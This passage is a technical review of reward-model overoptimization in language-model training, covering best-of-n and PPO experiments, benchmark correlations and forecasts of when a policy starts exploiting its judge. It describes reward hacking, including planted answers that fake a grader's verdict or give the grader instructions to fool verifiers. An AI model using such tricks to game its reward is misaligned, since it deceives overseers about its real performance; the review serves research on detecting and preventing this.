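In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran both best-of-n and PPO against the same judges, using open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the judges had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the judges' training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

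With clean labels, overoptimization was hard to see under best-of-n, even with 12,500 responses. It became visible once they flipped the labels. They mainly studied ensembles of five judges that differed only in their random seeds, either taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty when the judges disagreed. Under best-of-n, neither kind of ensemble showed any overoptimization. Under PPO without a KL penalty, both did, although less than a single judge. A best-of-n probe would therefore not have predicted that PPO would exploit these ensembles.

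PPO probably just optimized harder. Most of its runs stayed below 150 nats, but that range extends far beyond best-of-n's 8.4, even allowing for Coste and colleagues' different method of estimating divergence for PPO. The failures also differed. Best-of-n with a single judge selected short answers with invented facts, whereas PPO's answers became long and repetitive.

In the study, PPO changed the policy so slowly with the 1.3-billion-parameter judge that the researchers doubled the run to 6,000 steps, and the ensembles' advantage was clearer in the second half. The researchers also compared five judges trained on the same data with different seeds. The policy did not overoptimize against the judge with the highest error on held-out comparisons, but it did against others with lower error. A probe result may therefore not hold for a retrained judge, even with identical data and settings.

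### Forecasting a budget from the amount of preference data

If developers could calculate a safe amount of optimization from the size of the judge's training set, they would hardly need a probe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) come closest to such a rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much gold reward a policy can gain from M preference comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K.

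Their theoretical model treats the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a share p of these responses relevant. The policy knows the results of M pairwise comparisons and picks one relevant response. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

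The bound combines two limits, the first of which comes from divergence. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average gain is zero, and the average gain of a policy within K nats of it is at most σ√(2K). This limit grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence, as does the first part of the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give the policy no information about any other response. At best, the policy can pick the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, whose expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

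Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to the upper bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the result falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about √2 when the budgets are large. The order of growth is the same with noisy labels, though more noise lowers the guaranteed gain.

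In practice, K should grow as log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger K brings no further gain. Ten times as much preference data therefore supports only 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, n can grow in proportion to M.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy, which they did not train further, wrote the responses. They trained the judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that each judge reached. They also reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

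With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) fitted peak gold reward closely, with R² between 0.970 and 0.992. Growth in proportion to M or to √M fitted much worse, with R² of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the smallest judge under best-of-n. When the researchers drew labels at random according to the difference in gold scores, which changed about a third of them, R² for the √(log M) line dropped slightly, to between 0.947 and 0.963.

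These figures are high, but each comes from a fit to only ten judges, and a smooth curve with two free coefficients will often fit ten points well. With the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, log M and √(log M) fitted about equally well, with no significant difference between them. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range. With the larger judges and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

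The main limitation for forecasting is that the fits describe how high gold reward gets at its peak, but not the KL divergence at which the peak occurs, which a developer needs to set a budget. The advice on K comes from the theory alone, and it depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. Nobody can look p up for a real dataset. With 100,000 comparisons, the rule gives 11.5 nats if p is 1 and 4.6 nats if p is 0.001. These correspond to best-of-n with about 270,000 responses and about 270 responses, respectively.

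The theory doesn't predict a decline in gold reward, either. In its construction, the judge scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing harder against such a judge can't lower gold reward on average. Past the budget, the gain stops growing. The harm arises because real judges can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses. The formula therefore gives a limit on how much optimization can be useful, but not the point where damage begins.

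Label quality matters as well as quantity. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that best-of-n deteriorated beyond n = 32, or 2.5 nats, when the judge had little training data, which fits the rule. But it also cites an earlier study, *AlpacaFarm*, in which performance fell beyond n = 16 because a quarter of the labels were wrong, a problem that counting comparisons would not have revealed.

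The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. If a developer has found that gold reward peaks at 4 nats for a judge trained on 10,000 comparisons, the rule suggests about 6.3 nats for a similar judge trained on 100,000. Even this use is untested, and the developer still needs a probe to find the first peak.

### When the gold model is wrong

The gold models in these experiments make mistakes too, and the mistakes could distort the curves in either direction.

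A judge trained on a gold model's labels also learns some of that model's errors. If both overrate the same kind of response, optimization produces more of it, and the experiment could record the damage as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. This mismatch could move the peak a lot. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the experiment shows a peak at n = 1,400. If the gold model overrates optimized responses by 0.1d², true quality follows d(1 − 0.3d) and peaks at 2.8 nats, or about n = 43.

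They could also create the appearance of damage. Heavily optimized responses may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as to the judge. If the gold model underrates good but unusual responses, part of the measured fall may not be real.

Tasks with known answers can test this second possibility, because they don't need a learned model to supply the gold reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solve grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers. Accuracy rose to 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers, which is only 5.2 nats. Accuracy also rose and then fell with the other reward models they tried on the same problems. On two harder sets, accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5 percent to 8.5 percent (MATH-500, competition mathematics) and from 17.3 percent to 1.7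 percent (BigBench-Hard, a mix of reasoning tasks).

Overoptimization is therefore not just an artifact of a faulty gold model. But checking answers isn't perfectly reliable either. Yu and colleagues report that the reward model gave higher scores to long, detailed solutions that often left out the required answer format, and that on easier problems most responses contained the right answer but not all of them followed the format. Some of the measured decline may be correct answers that the checker marked wrong. This can't explain all of the decline, because in one example the solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a tidy step-by-step answer that halved the wrong person's amount of laundry and so got the wrong total.

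Yu and colleagues did not fit either of Gao and colleagues' formulas to their own results. The rise and fall has now appeared with several gold models and with exact answers, but the specific curves a developer would need to extrapolate are still based on learned gold models. If the judge and gold model share errors, those curves would overstate how far optimization can go. A developer who uses a strong reward model to grade a probe should treat the observed peak as a likely upper limit and have people grade some of the responses near it.

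## Comparisons of many reward models: does best-of-n rank them as training does?

A developer choosing between several judges needs only a ranking, not a full curve of gold reward for each one. Best-of-n can provide that ranking if the judges that look best under it also produce the best policies when used for training. Researchers who build reward model benchmarks make a similar assumption about their scores, and some have trained policies to check it.

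### Checking a cheap score against trained policies

The researchers first give every reward model a score that takes little compute, such as its accuracy on labelled responses or the quality of its best-of-16 picks. They then train one policy on each reward model, all from the same starting point, and measure how good the policies are. They calculate the correlation between the reward models' scores and the policies' quality. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rank orders.

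Because training is expensive, the correlation often rests on very few policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.77 from nine policies. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be almost useless for prediction or excellent.

One very bad reward model can also produce most of a correlation. If nine reward models are about equally good and a tenth is broken, the tenth will come last both on any sensible score and after training. The correlation will be high even if the score orders the other nine at random. *R-Align* (2026), a study of judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, has the opposite problem of too narrow a range. On one benchmark, the judges' accuracy ranged only from 73 to 76 percent, and its correlation with the quality of the trained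 policies was only 0.37. Accuracy could matter a great deal over a wider range and still correlate weakly over three percentage points.

The measured agreement also depends on the statistic. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares a benchmark's ranking of reward models with their ranking after PPO. The agreement is 0.93 by NDCG, a measure from search-engine research that gives most weight to the top of the list, but only 0.37 by Spearman's rank correlation. NDCG can stay high even when the ordering is poor, so a developer should check the rank correlation before trusting an NDCG above 0.9.

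### Decent reward models give similar PPO results

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, tested reward models with both best-of-n and PPO. Most items in the benchmark ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The researchers scored 113 reward models this way, then used each to pick among 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result had a correlation of 0.87 (95 percent interval 0.82 to 0.91).

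The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that it hardly mattered which one a reward model picked. A best-of-n probe needs prompts that the policy answers well only some of the time, because otherwise every judge will score about the same.

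They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, each time starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table below, the best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy and the training prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
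| Three trained on flipped preference labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the best-of-16 and PPO results have a Pearson correlation of 0.85, but this depends almost entirely on the worst reward model, which left the policy far below its starting score. The correlation drops to 0.18 without that model and to −0.41 without the worst two.

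Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation is −0.11 because their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points, even though their benchmark scores differ by nearly 19. The reward model with the weakest best-of-16 result produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly above the group's average.

PPO may be insensitive to the quality of the reward model above a fairly low threshold. Malik and colleagues point to an earlier study that also found similar PPO results from reward models of differing accuracy. But Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty, tried several settings, and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, which could have hidden some differences. A reward model that the policy began to exploit halfway through would get the same score as one that was never exploited, provided that both policies reached the same peak performance. The saturation therefore applies to the best policy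 a developer could get by stopping at the right moment, and is little help in predicting which run would go wrong if it continued.

### A mismatch that best-of-n misses

The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct had the best benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results of all 17. The top one reached 56.4 under best-of-16, but the policy trained on it with PPO scored 54.5, barely above the starting policy's 54.1. A developer who chose by best-of-16 would have picked this reward model and ended up with a policy about six points worse than the best one, whose reward model ranked tenth.

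Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to lineage. The Tulu policy and Llama 8B Instruct share a base model, but different developers fine-tuned them in different ways, which was apparently enough to spoil training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, so the penalty's original strength does not seem to explain it. Reward models trained on prompts from a different distribution than the PPO prompts also did worse, though less severely. These conclusions come from only five mismatched reward models.

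The study doesn't establish why a mismatched reward model can select good responses but train a policy badly. One possible reason is that reward models in a separate test slightly favoured text from their own base model or its relatives. This bias would have little effect in best-of-16, where every candidate comes from the policy, but training can move the policy towards the favoured style. Another possible reason is that training depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order, as Razin and colleagues found.

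Four comparable benchmarks also agreed better with best-of-n than with PPO across the 17 reward models, and their scores correlated closely with one another and with those on *RewardBench 2* (0.89 to 0.98). Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and retraining it on one's own policy and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

### Which cheap measurements predict training

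Best-of-n should also be compared with simpler measurements. A developer who already has labelled responses can calculate the judge's accuracy on pairs without running a probe.

Frick and colleagues compared best-of-n with training while building a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They had nine well-regarded reward models score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another chosen at random. They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models' answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

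The nine policies scored close together. On the Arena's usual scale, the best would win about 56 percent of votes against the worst. Four scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, though within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably do better. One with 340 billion parameters came last, and one with 7 billion did better than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family.

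Pairwise accuracy on a set of human preferences predicted the votes best. AUC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, predicted them less well. Measurements from best-of-n curves up to n = 32, such as the highest quality reached and the quality at the end, predicted the votes less well than accuracy on the same problems did. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 language models barely predicted the votes. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it tests single comparisons, whereas a ranking of whole models averages over them.

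They also found that a reward model's weakest areas were more informative than its average. They calculated its accuracy separately on categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, then took a low quantile of those results. The correlation with the votes rose to 0.80. They explain this by saying that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, even if the judge is good elsewhere. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Frick and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of metric and category, and the best of fifty unrelated measurements on nine policies would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 by luck. Luck is a greater concern for the low quantile than for plain accuracy, which most people would have chosen in advance.

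Frick and colleagues' training method also limits what we can learn about exploitation from their comparison. They ran DPO on a fixed set of responses from the starting policy. The reward model therefore never scored the policy's later responses, and its flaws could not compound through repeated scoring. They acknowledge that PPO may have different requirements and that best-of-n measurements may be more useful where overoptimization is a greater risk.

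In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues ran a test using PPO with no KL penalty. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as judges, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared how much the gold reward rose when they optimized against the judge with how much it rose when they optimized against the gold reward directly.

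A judge's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. Wen and colleagues call the overall relation weak, although a correlation of 0.61 would be useful to a developer who had no other information. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would.

The researchers also tested a small best-of-n probe as a predictor. Best-of-5 scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the PPO outcome. Pairwise accuracy had the same correlation when measured on the same five responses per prompt, and 0.64 when measured on just two responses. These results are within each other's margins of error, so in this setting best-of-5 predicted the PPO outcome no better than pairwise comparisons did. However, best-of-5 is only about 0.8 nats of KL divergence, and heavier selection might have predicted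 it better.

Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs set a high-quality response against a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues reason that PPO optimizes harder and therefore depends more on how the judge compares good responses. A probe meant to forecast training should therefore include comparisons between good responses.

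A judge's accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics performance under best-of-n, but only 0.15 after PPO. The researchers think that different kinds of prompts influence one another in training because they all change the same policy. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that is sound on mathematics will keep the policy's mathematics safe, since what the policy learns from the judge's errors in other subjects may carry over.

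Judges that give reasons can also be tested on their reasoning. In *R-Align*, a score that required sound reasoning as well as a correct verdict had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on the benchmark where verdicts alone reached 0.37. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may fail when the policy's responses change. It is not yet known whether the result holds for other judges, but checking a judge's reasoning requires no training.

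### Designing a benchmark around overoptimization

Researchers can validate a reward model benchmark by checking whether it identifies the reward models that lead to the worst overoptimization, as well as by comparing its scores with the quality of the final policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) validates benchmarks against the degree of overoptimization. This measure reflects both how well a reward model agrees with people's preferences and what kind of learning signal it gives the policy, whereas accuracy reflects only agreement with preferences.

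The group had developed part of this approach for a mathematical reasoning benchmark, described in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. In a synthetic setup, they trained reward models on different amounts of data and optimized against them with best-of-n and PPO. They tracked gold reward and the share of problems solved correctly to see whether answers kept improving as proxy reward rose. Scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with the results of the optimized policies, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated only weakly.

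They trace the difference to how the benchmarks pair responses. Suppose every correct solution in a test is short and every wrong one is long. A judge can get a perfect score by preferring short answers, and the test won't show that a policy could earn high rewards with short nonsense. Correct and incorrect responses should therefore resemble each other in everything except correctness. Each correct response should also be compared with several incorrect ones, because a judge can get a single comparison right by luck. Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusions in their later paper and add that the responses should come from a variety of models.

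They also warn against making the degree of overoptimization the sole target. Benchmark designs that tracked it very closely were worse at predicting some measures of downstream performance, so they recommend it as a tool for designing benchmarks and not as the end goal. For example, training against a low-variance judge brings little overoptimization but also little improvement, so a low degree of overoptimization could accompany poor downstream performance.

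### Whether the trained policy is the right standard

All of these comparisons judge cheaper tests by how well they predict the results of the trained policy. Chen and colleagues reject that standard because a full run is costly and noisy and includes safeguards, as the opening section described. They prefer to measure the quality of a reward model's top-ranked responses directly.

They devised the RETA metric to avoid the instability they had found in plain best-of-n. It averages the gold scores of the responses that the reward model ranks highest, usually the top quarter, and divides by the average gold score of all responses. A value of 1 means that the reward model does no better than chance. To calculate it, they had Llama2-7b-Chat write 256 responses to each of 100 prompts and GPT-4 grade every response. The grading cost $199, and anyone can reuse the grades to test another reward model.

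At least one reward model's accuracy score was misleading. A 3-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy on the standard test set, at 83 percent against 75 percent for the next best, but came ninth of ten on RETA. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data had leaked into its training. A ranking can also depend on how small a share of the responses one selects. A 0.3-billion-parameter reward model was better than a 7-billion-parameter one at picking out the top third or half of the responses, but worse at picking out the very best.

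That reversal matters for forecasting because averaging makes RETA steadier but also makes it select less strongly. Choosing at random from the top quarter applies only about as much optimization as best-of-10. Nearly all of the average comes from ordinary good responses, while training can push the policy towards the extremes.

Chen and colleagues' objections are persuasive for someone publishing a general ranking of reward models, but less so for a developer preparing one particular run. The KL penalty, the starting policy and the training settings will help to decide whether that run goes wrong, so they belong in the forecast. If the penalty will keep the policy away from a judge's worst errors, the developer wants the test to reflect that. The failures caused by mismatched lineage in *RewardBench 2* depended on the policy, so a test that always uses the same Llama2 responses could not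 have detected them. The objection that a single run is noisy still applies, and is a reason to repeat the run.

Chen and colleagues leave the relation between RETA and training results to future work. Until someone measures it, a good RETA score is evidence that a reward model selects responses well, but doesn't establish that the model is useful for training.

### Where best-of-n stops discriminating

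*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) provides the clearest case of best-of-n missing reward hacking. The researchers used several methods to train reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Three of the reward models performed similarly under best-of-n, but when the researchers ran PPO on a 1-billion-parameter policy, gold reward quickly deteriorated with two of them. The researchers tracked gold reward throughout training, so they could see a decline that a comparison of best checkpoints would have missed. The gold reward was also a learned model and may have misjudged some of the responses.

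At larger scale, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that reward models with better scores on RewardBench, a static benchmark, did not always produce better policies, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

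Some newer benchmarks are still not checked against training results. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling dialogue, checks its ranking of reward models only against best-of-16, with quality measured by textual similarity. This check supports using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n, but the evidence from PPO suggests that it gives little support for choosing one for training.

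For a developer who intends to train, best-of-n is most dependable at finding badly broken reward models, and even then the cutoff should be low. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment, a reward model trained on flipped labels scored 49.8 under best-of-16, and another, trained normally, scored 48.0. After PPO, the policy trained with the first scored 56.4 and the policy trained with the second scored 60.2, so a developer who discarded every reward model below 49 would have kept the worse of the two. Discarding only the two obvious failures, which scored 39.7 and 20.8, would have left 15 candidates whose order under best-of-16 was, if anything, the reverse of their order after training.

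## Forecasts from samples taken before any training

A developer can also forecast exploitation without optimizing against the judge. The developer samples answers from the starting policy, counts how often each flaw appears (its propensity), and tests how often the judge accepts answers with that flaw (the judge's false-positive rate). The product of these two rates is the flaw's exposure. Lyu and colleagues also multiply by the number of responses in a training step, so an exposure of 3 means that the judge is expected to reward about three responses with that flaw in the first step.

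Training reinforces a flaw only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so both factors matter. Wang tested forecasts based on judge statistics taken before training. Exposure also takes the policy into account.

### Planting flaws at known rates

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of faulty response to mathematics problems, none of which contains real mathematical work. Some are meaningless symbols or characters, some only assert that the answer is right, some imitate a grader's verdict or give the grader instructions, and some begin a solution and then stop. Thirteen come from an earlier study of verifiers, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

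To measure false-positive rates, the researchers fixed one string for each family and submitted it as the answer to 471 problems. They did this for seven judges with 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters, all of which compare an answer with a reference solution. They tested single strings because training reinforces the exact strings the policy writes, and a string's acceptance rate could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

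To plant the strings, the researchers fine-tuned the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the strings. They split the families at random into three groups and rotated the doses in a Latin square, so that every family received every dose once:

| Share of fine-tuning examples, per family | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
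| Group A (5 families) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Group B (5 families) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Group C (4 families) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

In ordinary training data, the flaws a policy writes most often might also be the ones its judge most often accepts, which would make it impossible to tell which factor mattered. Here the dose of each flaw was independent of its false-positive rate, and the researchers could compare each flaw with itself at a different dose. After fine-tuning, they measured the actual propensities by sampling 4,000 answers per set of problems, about 5 percent of the number of responses in one of their training runs.

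The 36 training runs used two sets of problems: hard ones, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, the two problem sets and three seeds. Nine more runs used the other three judges on the hard problems, and three control runs used a policy with no planted flaws. Each run had 300 GRPO steps with no KL penalty, and each step used 256 responses (eight answers to each of 32 problems).

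### Naming the first flaw

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 33 runs with planted flaws and in none of the controls. The table compares three scores available before training. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Runs in which it named the first exploited flaw (of 12) | AUROC on the core runs |
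|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure. Most unexploited flaws were ones the judge hardly ever accepted, and any test of the judge will identify those. Choosing among the flaws that the judge does accept is harder, and the false-positive rate gave the correct choice only half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited flaw had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

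The 12 runs are not fully independent because they start from only three fine-tuned policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each from its own policy. Each policy had two planted flaws, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs of flaws for which exposure gave a different prediction from one of its factors, either propensity or the judge's false-positive rate. In one run, the policy wrote flaw A in 2.1 percent of responses and flaw B in 0.6 percent, while the judge accepted A 61 percent of the time and B 90 percent. Exposure was 3.3 for A and 1.35 for B, and the policy exploited A first. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six runs. The false-positive rate was wrong in the four runs designed to test it, and propensity was wrong in the other two.

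The researchers recorded these predictions before training, so they couldn't have chosen the score to fit the results. However, they only trained policies for which the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the second highest, and they dropped one planned pairing because it was too uncertain which flaw ranked first. The six successes therefore don't show how well exposure distinguishes between two flaws with similar scores.

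They also simulated a patch by repeating four core runs with one flaw rejected by rule. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. They had chosen runs in which the two scores disagreed, so the zero exaggerates how poorly the false-positive rate predicts in general. The patches achieved little, because in the two runs where the rule blocked the flaw that had originally come first, another flaw took its place and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. A developer who audits exposure should therefore patch several of the top-ranked flaws at once.

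### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 runs that showed exploitation used hard problems. A flaw with an exposure of 1.92 spread on hard problems, while flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy ones. This difference comes from how GRPO assigns credit.

GRPO divides each response's distance from its group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and accepts a share q of a group of eight. The average is q. The standard deviation, using the usual division by seven instead of eight, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response lies 1 − q above the average, so its advantage is

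(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

A rejected response lies q below the average, and the same calculation gives it −√(7q/(8(1 − q))).

| Accepted responses in the group | Advantage of an accepted response | Advantage of a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

A faulty response that fools the judge counts seven times as much when the judge rejects the other seven responses in its group as when it accepts six of them. In the first ten steps, the three exploitable core judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of responses to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted faulty response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7 percent of faulty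 responses on both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

A smaller advantage for accepted responses would only slow a flaw down. What can stop it altogether is the cost of the times it fails. If the judge accepts a flaw with probability f, averaging the two advantages gives a result proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Training reinforces a flaw only if the judge accepts samples containing it more often than it accepts the rest of the group, whose acceptance rate is q. If the judge accepts a flaw 60 percent of the time, the policy does better on hard problems, where q is about 0.2, by writing the flaw than by trying to solve the problem. On easy problems, where q is about 0.64, the policy does better by solving the problem, and training gradually removes the flaw.

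Multiplying this expected advantage by propensity gives a refined score, which raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the gain came from the easy problems, where plain exposure had produced false alarms. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a secondary analysis, and the refinement did not correct the one failed prediction among the patched runs. In that case, the flaw ranked highest by exposure never spread. The judge accepted it 30 percent of the time, barely more often than it accepted the policy's ordinary output (26 percent). The refined score ranked a different wrong candidate first.

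The evidence that difficulty affects exploitation is reasonably good. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation occurred only on the hard set in 7 pairs and only on the easy set in none. However, the two sets also differed in their mix of sources, and the researchers did not train on sets from a single source. The researchers calculated that in variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, an accepted fault would still earn about twice as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

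A probe should use problems the policy usually fails and record how often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary answers. A flaw that looks harmless on a general mix of prompts could spread once training moves on to harder ones.

### From exposure to onset

In the main runs, a flaw collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its onset. If the required number is roughly fixed, doubling the exposure should halve the time to onset, and the results fit this well. Over the 12 first onsets, the step was approximately

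onset step = 281 / exposure^1.03

The 90 percent window around this estimate runs from a little over half the predicted step to a little under twice that step. Lyu and colleagues used the formula to record windows for the later runs, and the onset fell inside the window in all nine cases where they had named the flaw correctly. In all six runs with two planted flaws, though, the onset came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 of the predicted step.

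Suppose 4 percent of a policy's responses have a flaw that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time. With 256 responses per step, the judge rewards about 6 flawed responses per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.6), so it takes about 50 steps to reward 300 of them. The fitted formula gives step 43, with a window from about 23 to 81.

The policy without planted flaws gave only 19 faulty responses in 174,760. Even if the judge accepted all of them, they would earn less than 0.03 rewards per step, and collecting 300 would take over 10,000 steps. A 300-step run would contain about eight faulty responses. When the researchers trained this policy against one of the more exploitable judges, they counted five.

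The estimate of 10,000 steps assumes that the policy keeps writing the flaw at its initial rate until onset. But each reward makes the flaw more likely, and the flaws that won in these experiments were rewarded at 1.2 to 3.4 times their initial rate. This makes little difference to the forecast over the 50 or so steps that a common flaw needs, but it could change the forecast greatly over thousands of steps. If the frequency of the flaw in the first example instead grew by a fixed percentage per step and reached onset at step 50, a flaw that started at the natural rate and grew equally fast would reach onset at about step 270. The same observation therefore supports a forecast of either 270 or 10,000 steps, depending on how a flaw's frequency grows while it is rare.

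The quiet control runs and the count of five faulty responses are evidence against the faster forecast. Razin and colleagues' analysis of a simplified policy also supports the slower one, because the time a rare response takes to become likely under that policy is inversely proportional to its initial probability. But the natural exposure is about 70 times lower than that of any flaw that came first in these experiments, so nobody has tested the rule near that level.

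A 300-step run with no visible exploitation shows that no flaw started with an exposure much above 2, which corresponds to rewarded faults in about one response in 130. It provides very little evidence about a flaw that starts at one in 1,000. By the constant-rate estimate, such a flaw takes about 1,200 steps to become widespread even if the judge always accepts it, so the run would look the same at step 300 whether or not the flaw later became widespread.

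Sampling the policy can also miss flaws. If a flaw is absent from all 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure is below about 0.19 with 95 percent confidence. At the constant rate, a flaw just under that limit would be rewarded 300 times by about step 1,600. An audit of this size is adequate for a 300-step run, but a developer planning several thousand steps would need many more samples. The required number of rewards will also change with the training settings. In their coding experiments, Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate of exploitation does not determine onset.

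### When another flaw takes over

Exposure forecasts only the first exploited flaw. In the three takeovers among the runs designed to pit exposure against the false-positive rate, the second planted flaw reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. Its initial exposure was 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any flaw that came first.

The expected-advantage formula explains this too. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of the policy's responses to hard problems, so a flaw accepted 61 percent of the time gains from nearly every comparison. Once that flaw fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate rises to about 61 percent and the flaw stops gaining, but a flaw accepted 90 percent of the time still gains. At this stage, the second flaw's propensity matters only in that the policy must still write it occasionally.

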